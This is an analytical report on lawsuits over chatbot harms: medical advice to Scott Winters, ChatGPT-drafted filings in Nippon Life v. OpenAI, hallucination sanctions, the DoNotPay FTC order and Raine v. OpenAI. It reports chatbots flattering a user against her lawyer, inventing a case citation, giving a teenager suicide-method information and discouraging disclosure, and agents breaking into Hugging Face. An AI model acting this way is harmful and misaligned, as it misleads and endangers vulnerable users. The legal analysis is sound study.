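The first point is weaker as a reply to this complaint. Winters says that for months ChatGPT gave him a detailed diagnosis and treatment plan. If so, OpenAI is defending what its product did by citing a rule about how customers should use it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT, and could have made it refer him to a doctor when he couldn't stand up, regardless of its terms on relying on the chatbot.

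OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 contained a clause on tailored advice that requires a licence. Winters's lawyers read it as forbidding users to obtain personalised medical advice without a licensed professional, and they criticise the company for adding the rule so late. On that reading, anyone who did what Winters did while that policy was in force would have broken it, which would give OpenAI another defence. The clause more plausibly applied to people who provide such advice to others.

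#### What he wants, and where the case stands

Winters brings eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and unlicensed practice of medicine. One relies partly on a California statute about AI that implies it has a healthcare licence, but the statute took effect almost six months after his embolism. Some of the drafting seems to come from earlier cases about suicide and delusions. For example, the complaint asks for damages that belong to a dead person's successors, although Winters is alive.

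Besides money, he wants the court to order OpenAI to build in refusals to diagnose or treat that users cannot bypass, to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, and to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. An audit would address the triage results directly. Ending the conversation seems riskier, since a person with chest pain might need to reread the advice to call an ambulance. A complete refusal to discuss diagnosis would also have stopped ChatGPT from telling Winters that he might have a clot.

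CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported the filing on 22 July. ArentFox Schiff write that the court has since placed the case with other suits in a joint proceeding called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the proceeding began in February 2026 with twelve cases, most of them about psychological harm and suicide. The Florida man's case differs from most of these because it concerns blood clots, but he makes the same complaints about memory, flattery and long conversations.

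The proceeding is still at an early stage. In August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

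Winters's suit is probably not the first attempt to make a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice, though press coverage presented it as the first known one. Leila Turner-Scott had already sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of her son, Sam Nelson, a student to whom ChatGPT had given information about drug doses and interactions. Her suit also alleges unlicensed practice of medicine and asks for a pause of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o, the model that Winters used and wants the court to order destroyed.

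On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Their allegations include dangerous medical advice. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. Courts in eight states may therefore have to consider much the same argument about what OpenAI told the public.

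## Law: chatbots and research tools that do legal work

The plaintiffs in the health lawsuits against OpenAI are mostly its users or their families. In one of the first big cases over a chatbot's legal work, an insurance company is suing OpenAI because the insurer had to answer dozens of court papers that its opponent had drafted with ChatGPT. Unlike that user, the insurer never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the disclaimers in them probably don't bind it, but both the insurer and OpenAI still rely on OpenAI's rules on professional advice.

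### A settled claim and a year of filings

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The account below comes from its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre, the user, is not a party to the suit, and no party represents her.

Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. In 2019 she claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and the insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer counted as disabled under the policy. She sued, then settled in January 2024. The insurer paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

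A year later she had doubts and asked her lawyer about reopening the case. He replied that she had signed a release and the case was over. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT's answer was yes, on the grounds that he had invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility for her dissatisfaction. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to get out of the settlement.

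ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b) of the federal rules of procedure, which lets a judge set aside a final judgment for reasons such as new evidence or fraud. In the motion, she argued that her own lawyer had pressured her to sign a blank signature page, and that the agreement reached her late and contained terms she hadn't known about. The part of the rule on fraud covers misconduct by an *opposing* party, so it was poorly suited to a complaint about her own lawyer. She filed the motion on 22 January 2025, and three weeks later the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". After that first motion she filed 21 more, along with a subpoena and eight notices and statements.

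By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added the insurer to it. Over the following year she filed 44 motions and similar papers in that case, along with 14 requests that the court accept certain facts without proof. One of these filings relied on *Carr v. Gateway*, which she cited as a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina. No decision with that name and citation exists. When the insurer's side asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT gave the same citation and a summary of the ruling. In another filing, after the judge had given one of the insurer's lawyers more time, she asked the judge to make him prove that he had been injured in an accident.

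Dela Torre told the court that she regarded ChatGPT as a tool designed for people who, like her, were representing themselves. To attribute individual filings to ChatGPT, the insurer, Nippon Life, relies mainly on style, including the phrasing, the layout and small scales-of-justice icons next to some headings. That is decent evidence that she used a chatbot heavily, but weaker evidence that it drafted any particular filing. OpenAI's own records could presumably show whether it did.

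### What the insurer claims

The insurer brings three claims under Illinois law and seeks $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from giving Dela Torre any more legal help and from practising law in Illinois.

| Claim | What the insurer has to show | OpenAI's alleged part |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally caused Dela Torre to break it, without justification | She told ChatGPT about the settlement, and it drafted the papers that broke it |
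| Abuse of process | Someone used the courts improperly and for an ulterior purpose | ChatGPT helped her file papers meant to punish the insurer |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI did a lawyer's work without a licence | ChatGPT gave her advice, did research and drafted court papers |

The first claim depends on OpenAI having known about the settlement, but Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation. The insurer answers that OpenAI monitors its product and trained it to keep users talking, which gave ChatGPT a motive to encourage her. A court would have to accept that a company knows whatever its customers type into its software. That would have odd results in other cases, since an email provider would then know about every settlement its customers discuss.

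It is also debatable whether the motion broke the contract. Rule 60(b) lets people ask a judge to undo a judgment, and the judge denied this request. The second lawsuit is the stronger example of a breach, because she sued the insurer again over a policy on which she had released all her claims.

### The October 2025 clause

OpenAI's revised usage policy of 29 October 2025 barred tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The insurer Nippon Life says nothing in OpenAI's earlier terms stopped people from using ChatGPT for legal advice or drafting. It argues that OpenAI knew people used it this way, and that its failure to forbid the practice earlier shows it was complicit.

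The insurer's account of the history is questionable. When the clause appeared, OpenAI said it was not new, and Klyman's survey of usage policies supports this, since OpenAI was already among the developers that restricted legal advice in April 2024. The insurer also implies that OpenAI changed its Model Spec on the same day to stop ChatGPT from giving legal help. But Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked, and that OpenAI had not changed how its models behaved.

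Correcting the date doesn't help OpenAI much, though. If the rule was older, OpenAI had already decided that tailored legal advice needed a professional's involvement by the time ChatGPT drafted Dela Torre's first motion in January 2025. OpenAI had written the restriction into its policy but had not trained the model to follow it.

Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government saw the clause mainly as a way to move liability away from OpenAI. Brenda Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, thought the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, pointed out that a client suing for malpractice usually needs an agreement to provide legal advice, so a company that says it gives none is harder to sue. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel added that OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking its terms. None of this helps OpenAI against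 an insurer that isn't suing as a customer.

### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the insurer's lawsuit. It wrote that ChatGPT "is not a person" and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal ...", as quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that the insurer was merely frustrated at having to defend itself against someone without a lawyer. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argued that the insurer should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

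OpenAI told the court in its motion that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and "entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so". If the October clause of the usage policy forbade people to get tailored legal help for their own cases, OpenAI would have been defending a use that its own rule banned. Its statement makes more sense if the clause covers only advice given to others. That reading also undermines the insurer's argument about the date, because such a ban would not have covered Dela Torre even if OpenAI had written it years earlier.

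OpenAI's best argument is probably that courts already have ways to deal with bad filings. The judge in Dela Torre's cases could reject bad motions, and did reject the first one. Judges can also fine people who file frivolous papers or require them to get permission before filing more. If those powers are adequate, the insurer doesn't need a new kind of claim against a software company. The insurer would reply that it still had to spend about $300,000, and that Dela Torre, who says she is impoverished, is unlikely to pay it back.

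On 9 October 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reviewed the arguments on both sides of the case. The case was still pending, and the insurer had filed its response to OpenAI's motion.

### Can software practise law?

Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly, to include preparing court papers and giving clients any advice connected with the law. By that definition, ChatGPT clearly did a lawyer's work for Dela Torre, and Kalish thinks a friend without a licence who did the same would clearly be guilty of unauthorized practice. People may represent themselves, but that exemption does not cover anyone who helps them.

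The statute the insurer chose bars any "person" from practising law without a licence, and OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a person. Illinois also has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls it the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives customers legal advice, and notes that the insurer didn't use it. The insurer has instead tried to shift the focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI, the defendant, by arguing that a company is responsible for its tool.

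The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT can know or intend anything. Mealey's' *OpenAI* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that a tool that predicts likely outputs cannot encourage anyone to do anything or have the knowledge that the interference claim requires. The insurer cites legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise, which courts usually treat as signs of intent in people. It also cites OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and referred to what they knew.

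Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers and then calling it a next-word generator. The two descriptions don't really conflict, since a law library also helps such people without knowing anything. The language about Hugging Face is more awkward for OpenAI. Still, engineers often say that a program "knows" or "wants" something because that is the shortest way to describe what happened, and a court could reasonably decline to treat such language as an admission.

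Bloomberg Government recounts two cases in which earlier technologies raised the same difficulty. In 1967, a court convicted a man without a law licence of a misdemeanour for publishing a bestselling book on estate planning, but the conviction was later overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014, South Carolina's supreme court held that LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms, was not practising law, because it only put customers' own answers into the documents. ChatGPT did much more than fill in Dela Torre's answers, since it chose the rule to rely on and wrote the arguments.

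Licensing laws began with a concern that does fit her story. In an 1841 case about a court paper that an unlicensed agent had signed for a litigant, the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the state's law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But the laws also protect lawyers from competition, which makes some people suspicious of them. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, seems to have the profession in mind as well as the public. In *The practice nobody licensed* (2026), he warns that if nobody is responsible when AI practises law, "we might be abolishing our profession".

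### The argument from product design

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that OpenAI is a manufacturer that released a badly designed product, and that the licensing question is the wrong one. American law treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and it was foreseeable that people in lawsuits would ask ChatGPT what to do. The essay proposes that a legal chatbot should be built to always refuse to give conclusions about a particular person's case, that it should tell the user what information it lacks about the court and the state of the proceedings, and that outsiders should check it before release.

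This has several advantages. A judge wouldn't have to decide whether software can be a lawyer, and a ruling about design would apply to every user, which could avoid separate lawsuits over individual conversations. A manufacturer also generally can't escape liability for a dangerous design by adding a disclaimer. The essay presents the October 2025 clause, which it misdates to 2024, as a sign that OpenAI recognised the risk and dealt with it in the terms instead of in the product.

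But the essay makes the insurer's case look stronger than it is. It says the insurer, Nippon Life, blames OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT's bar-exam results for Dela Torre's belief that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. The complaint does mention that ChatGPT passed the exam, but only to introduce the point that it has no licence. The essay also suggests that the interference and abuse claims require only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings, but Nippon Life's own list of what it must prove for interference includes knowledge and intention.

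Product liability is also a problematic remedy because it exists mainly for people who have been hurt or whose property has been damaged. Illinois courts generally don't let plaintiffs use it to recover purely financial losses, such as the insurer's legal fees. The insurer invoked product liability in responding to OpenAI's motion, according to Kalish, but the complaint contains no such claim.

It also isn't obvious where the refusals should begin. According to the essay, the crucial moment came when ChatGPT assessed the lawyer's letter and told Dela Torre that his advice was wrong. But the insurer says ChatGPT's answer was about the lawyer's tone and Dela Torre's feelings. A filter for legal conclusions might well have allowed that answer, even though it led her to fire the lawyer. A less flattering model, or one that said the lawyer was probably right about the release, would have done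 more good than a refusal.

### People without lawyers

The case for allowing these uses rests on the many people who go to court without a lawyer. OpenAI described ChatGPT to the judge as "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice in courts". Someone facing eviction may have no help except a chatbot's, and a rule that reserves legal advice to lawyers does little to protect her. Roberts thought the October clause would mainly hurt people who represent themselves, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice regardless of the policy.

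Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of the papers filed by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the exact figure may be off. It also doesn't measure the papers' quality, since a chatbot that made a muddled but valid complaint clear would raise the figure too.

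Dela Torre had a lawyer who gave her correct advice, so she is not a typical example of someone the legal system left without help. ChatGPT gave her a worse second opinion and then helped her act on it at a rate she could hardly have managed alone, particularly with injured hands. Stanford Law School is more sympathetic to her, and finds it ironic that an insurer with plenty of lawyers is suing over the help one person got from the only legal resource she could reach. That view is fair about the imbalance between them, but less fair in describing ChatGPT as her only option.

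Chatbot-drafted filings also burden people who never used the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns businesses to expect more frivolous or defective lawsuits. A landlord with two flats could be sued as easily as an insurer, and would have less money to pay for a response. Cheap drafting helps people with good claims and people with hopeless ones, and nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how many of each there are.

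Someone who prepares a case with a chatbot may also lose the confidentiality they would have with a lawyer. Stanford Law School describes two rulings from 10 February 2026 that seem to conflict. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a criminal defendant could not keep documents he had produced with the consumer version of Claude from prosecutors. His reasons included that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose users' data, including to governments. In Michigan, a judge protected materials that a woman representing herself had prepared with ChatGPT, partly because she was in effect her own lawyer. Dela Torre's position would fall between the two, since she uploaded her lawyer's letter before she took over the case.

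### Tools sold to lawyers

Companies that sell AI products to lawyers have made bolder promises about accuracy. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant publishers of American case law, sell research tools in which a language model answers questions using documents from the publisher's database. LexisNexis advertised the linked citations in its tool as "hallucination-free".

In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested tools from both companies on more than 200 legal questions. The tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4 on its own, as one would expect of tools that can look things up. These rates are now out of date because they describe early versions of the products, built on models that have since been surpassed.

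The errors that the Stanford researchers counted included answers that linked to a real case which didn't support the statement. A vendor can therefore keep a promise about "linked citations" while its tool misdescribes the law. A lawyer who checks only whether the case is real will miss the mistake. Reading every case will catch it, but uses up some of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

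### Who pays for an invented case

The person who signs a court filing is normally responsible for any false citations in it. Under the federal rules, anyone who files a paper, whether a lawyer or a person representing themselves, certifies that they have looked into the law and the facts with reasonable care. The judge doesn't need to know which software produced a false citation, and the software company isn't involved in the case.

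In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after ChatGPT had invented decisions for them. Penalties since then have varied a good deal:

- A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for motions that contained invented cases and quotations. The amount was one cent below the level at which California law requires a report to the State Bar, as Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* explains.
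- A federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, for relying on fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The report is Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- In Florida, a judge only warned a medical marijuana company's in-house lawyer, after calling a motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst". Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* adds that the company also lost the motion.

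The $999.99 penalty looks like a deliberate kindness, since it let the judge punish the lawyer without triggering a report that might have followed him or her for years. The Massachusetts penalty was much harsher, because the lawyer lost the work as well as the money, and his clients had to do without him.

It is reasonable for a vendor to tell lawyers to check the output, because they are trained to read cases, charge for doing it, and know or should know by now that chatbots invent citations. The same instruction is much less useful to someone like Dela Torre, who used ChatGPT to check her lawyer's advice. She could have searched for *Carr v. Gateway* and found nothing at that citation, but she wasn't trained to judge whether a real case supported her argument, and she needed a lawyer to check that.

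In its complaint against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life cites *Mata* as proof that ChatGPT has a record of inventing cases. The judge in *Mata* held the lawyers responsible, but the decision gave OpenAI public notice of the problem about a year and a half before Dela Torre filed her first motion.

### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

Customers and regulators have had more success against a company that openly sold its software as a lawyer. DoNotPay, which was selling subscriptions to its online legal service well before ChatGPT was widely known, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". Its chief executive said the company wanted "to replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence". DoNotPay also claimed to fight companies and the government across two hundred areas of law.

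In March 2023, customers brought a class action in California, alleging that the service was a website that put customers' information into "substandard" legal documents, and was neither a robot nor a lawyer. Truth in Advertising, a group that tracks deceptive marketing, lists the suit as pending, though its entry may be out of date.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced its own complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024. The company's website had displayed a glowing quotation credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the FTC traced it to an opinion piece by a high-school student on a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

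The more serious charge was that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer, either through its own employees or by hiring lawyers to check the quality of its documents and advice. According to the complaint, as quoted by Techdirt, none of the service's technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law, or on applying that law to the facts of a case. The service ran partly on ChatGPT, through OpenAI's developer interface, which made DoNotPay a deployer of OpenAI's technology. DoNotPay made a promise about the combined product that OpenAI had not made about its own.

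The FTC only had to allege that DoNotPay had made claims about its performance without evidence. It did not have to show that anyone had received bad advice. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, and the FTC (2025) announced the final order after a unanimous vote in January 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000 and to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, telling them in prescribed words that without sufficient evidence "we can't advertise that DoNotPay acts like a real lawyer".

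The FTC's *Decision and Order* is fairly specific about what counts as acting like a lawyer. DoNotPay may not claim, without proof, that its service applies the law to a subscriber's particular situation, or that it draws on legal expertise to avoid complications in a small-claims case. Proof means tests or studies by qualified people, using methods that the profession accepts as reliable. DoNotPay also may not mislead customers about savings on legal fees. The order runs for 20 years, and the company must keep its evidence on file, including any tests or complaints that cast doubt on its advertising.

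The restrictions extend beyond law to any professional service that DoNotPay might offer online, such as accounting, translation and medicine. When members of the public proposed changes to the order, the FTC declined and said the broad ban was meant to stop the company from overstating its abilities again.

The order doesn't stop DoNotPay from drafting demand letters or helping people file small claims, and the Commission never had to decide whether the company's software was practising law. If DoNotPay tests the service properly and finds that it performs as well as a lawyer, it can advertise that.

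## Self-harm and sexualised images: when the vendor says the user broke the rules

The regulators who pursued DoNotPay accused only the company. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, OpenAI has responded partly by saying that the boy broke its rules. In January 2026, when people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of strangers, Elon Musk similarly said that those users would bear the consequences. The Grok users deserved far more blame than the boy did, but in both cases the vendor's part in the harm still has to be determined.

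### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He died on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The following account comes from *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), and OpenAI disputes much of it.

By late autumn Adam was telling ChatGPT about his loneliness and anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. His parents allege that over the next few months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes with a brief mention of crisis services. They also say it discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might notice and offered to draft a suicide note. When he said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see".

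The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, which the Florida pastor Scott Winters also used. Like Winters, they object to its memory and flattery, and they add that it kept prompting Adam to say more. By March 2025, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

The parents also blame OpenAI's safety rules. According to the complaint, Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week and left contradictions in the Model Spec. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. The parents contrast the rules on copyright, which required the model to refuse outright, with those on suicide, which only required it to "take extra care".

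Outsiders can check one of their points about testing against OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on single harmful questions, and the model got a perfect score for refusing requests for self-harm instructions. It scored lower when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. Adam's conversations lasted for months, so the first test measured something rather different from the way he used the product.

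OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as good company, though not as a place to discuss suicide. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces this promotion from the launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI praised for "more natural human-computer interaction", to GPT-5, which was supposed to feel like "chatting with a helpful friend". The GPT-5 slogan appeared after Adam's death, so it can't have influenced him. But OpenAI had already written, in a report on GPT-4o, that users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less. A company that expects customers to treat its product as a friend should also expect some of them to confide in it, including about suicide.

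### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that he felt ignored by people he had turned to. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

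In the passage that drew the most anger, OpenAI wrote that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Booth (2025), who quoted the filing in the *Guardian*, adds that OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.

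OpenAI says Adam Raine broke three of its rules, which IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* lists from an NBC News report. Teenagers need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, users may not bypass its protective measures, and nobody may use it for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI also claims immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post on their services. The law does not protect a company from liability for content it creates, even in part.

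ChatGPT, not another user, wrote the messages the Raines complain about, so Section 230 immunity looks like a poor fit. OpenAI could argue that the model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's prompts, but a newspaper columnist does much the same and the newspaper is still liable. Courts have also been reluctant to apply Section 230 to the design of social media, even though users write the posts. Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reported that a California judge had again rejected the defence and sent three cases about harm to young users to trial. Another California judge tentatively refused TikTok the same protection over features that the state calls addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

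### A rule that people in crisis will break

Klyman's doubt about holding vulnerable users to a ban on self-harm content applies to Adam. The threat of losing a subscription won't deter someone who is thinking about suicide. If the rule affects them at all, it may stop them from telling anyone, including the chatbot, which might at least have given them a crisis line number.

In practice, OpenAI doesn't treat these conversations as forbidden. It says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to steer people who express suicidal intent towards professional help, which requires the model to take part in the conversation. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Tuquero calculates that this is about 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. On a literal reading of the policy, many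 of them are breaking the rules, but OpenAI normally responds by offering them support.

In daily use, OpenAI treats a message about suicide as a sign that someone needs help, but in its answer to the Raines it treats such messages as a breach of the rule. The everyday approach is a much better policy, and it makes OpenAI's answer to the Raines hard to defend.

The rule against bypassing safeguards could help OpenAI more, since a user who deliberately tricks a product has a weaker complaint when it fails. How much it helps depends on what Adam did and how much effort it took. If the Model Spec really required ChatGPT to assume good intentions, the safeguard was weak, because a 16-year-old could get past it by offering an innocent explanation.

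### A contract with a 16-year-old

Minors in California can make contracts, but they can generally cancel them before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies in that period, his heirs or personal representative can cancel for him, so the Raines may be able to set aside the terms that OpenAI relies on. The wrongful death claim also belongs to them rather than to Adam, and they didn't sign up for his account.

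OpenAI doesn't necessarily need a contract, though. It can present the rules as instructions for safe use and ask a jury to assign some of the fault to Adam for ignoring them, which would reduce the damages. But juries are supposed to judge a teenager against other teenagers, and this one was ill. OpenAI would also have to deal with its own word "unforeseeable", which is difficult for a company that trains its model to handle such conversations and counts them every week. (Whether a seller must guard against misuse that it can foresee is a doctrine of product liability in its own right.)

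The parental-permission rule has a more practical weakness. Until September 2025, when OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link an account to a teenager's, the rule depended largely on teenagers asking their parents and on parents knowing there was something to ask about. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. If it had, that record should have prompted a check.

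It is also unclear whether parental permission would have made a difference. Many parents would have agreed to let their child use ChatGPT for homework, and it could still have given the same answers.

### What OpenAI's systems detected

OpenAI runs automated moderation software that scores messages for signs of self-harm and other problems. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. The Raines say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

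If they are accurate, these figures are the most damaging part of the complaint. Under contract law, a party that knows about a breach and carries on regardless may lose the right to complain about it later. For example, a landlord who accepts rent for a year from a tenant with a forbidden dog would struggle to evict him over the dog. Vendors usually try to prevent this with a clause saying that they don't waive their terms by failing to enforce them, but the company would still have to explain to a jury why it did nothing.

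A classifier's flag doesn't mean that a person at OpenAI knew, which is also a difficulty for the insurer Nippon Life. The Raines are in a stronger position because OpenAI built this software specifically to look for self-harm. But most of the flags were uncertain, and the software gave the last image Adam sent a self-harm score of 0%. That was a terrible failure of detection, but it doesn't support the allegation that OpenAI saw the final danger and ignored it.

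OpenAI can act against an account when it decides to. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already suspended the account of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend before a California judge ordered the company to keep it locked. Suspending Adam's account might have been wrong, since it could have left him more isolated. But OpenAI could instead, for example, have had a person review his conversations or restricted the model to a short supportive reply.

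### The best case for OpenAI

OpenAI's defence is better than the reaction to the word "misuse" suggested. The sentence containing that word applies only if a court finds that ChatGPT had some causal role. Lawyers also tend to include every defence they can think of, because defendants risk losing any they leave out of their first answer.

The company's main argument is about what caused Adam's death. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and he had apparently been at risk for years. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The company later added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. A jury that reads all the transcripts may see that the chatbot repeatedly urged Adam to talk to someone.

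OpenAI can also argue that the alternatives are worse than they sound. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide would abandon people just when they have finally told someone. OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police because doing so would expose very private conversations. With over a million conversations about suicide a week, even a very accurate system would make thousands of mistakes, both missing people at risk and flagging people who are not.

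The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that ChatGPT often did what OpenAI had trained it to do, but also that it repeatedly detected a crisis and kept responding. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". If both sides' counts are right, ChatGPT made roughly one referral for every four flagged messages, though the two sides may have counted different things.

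### Where the case stands

The Raines wanted to keep their case separate from the others against OpenAI, but OpenAI wanted it in the joint proceeding that now includes Winters's suit. Judge Stephen Murphy put it there in an order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). He also paused all the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over.

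The proceeding has grown since. In July, lawyers told the new judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. The Raines' case was still undecided at the start of December.

A federal case in Florida offers a limited comparison. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that a judge had let most claims against Character.AI proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The ruling did not decide the merits of those claims.

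OpenAI has meanwhile changed the product. It said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which address the weakness the Raines identified in its earlier testing.

### The states' suits

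By contrast, the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 mainly allege, according to Bernard and Hendrix, that the company told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, and its Attorney General also wants Altman held personally liable.

OpenAI can't easily answer these suits by saying that a teenager broke its usage policy. The states never agreed to its terms, and they are asking whether its public statements were true, which a user's breach has little bearing on.

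Some of the states' evidence is stronger than the rest. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, which parents may well use to decide what a child can install. They also cite OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, but it is less likely that many parents relied on those.

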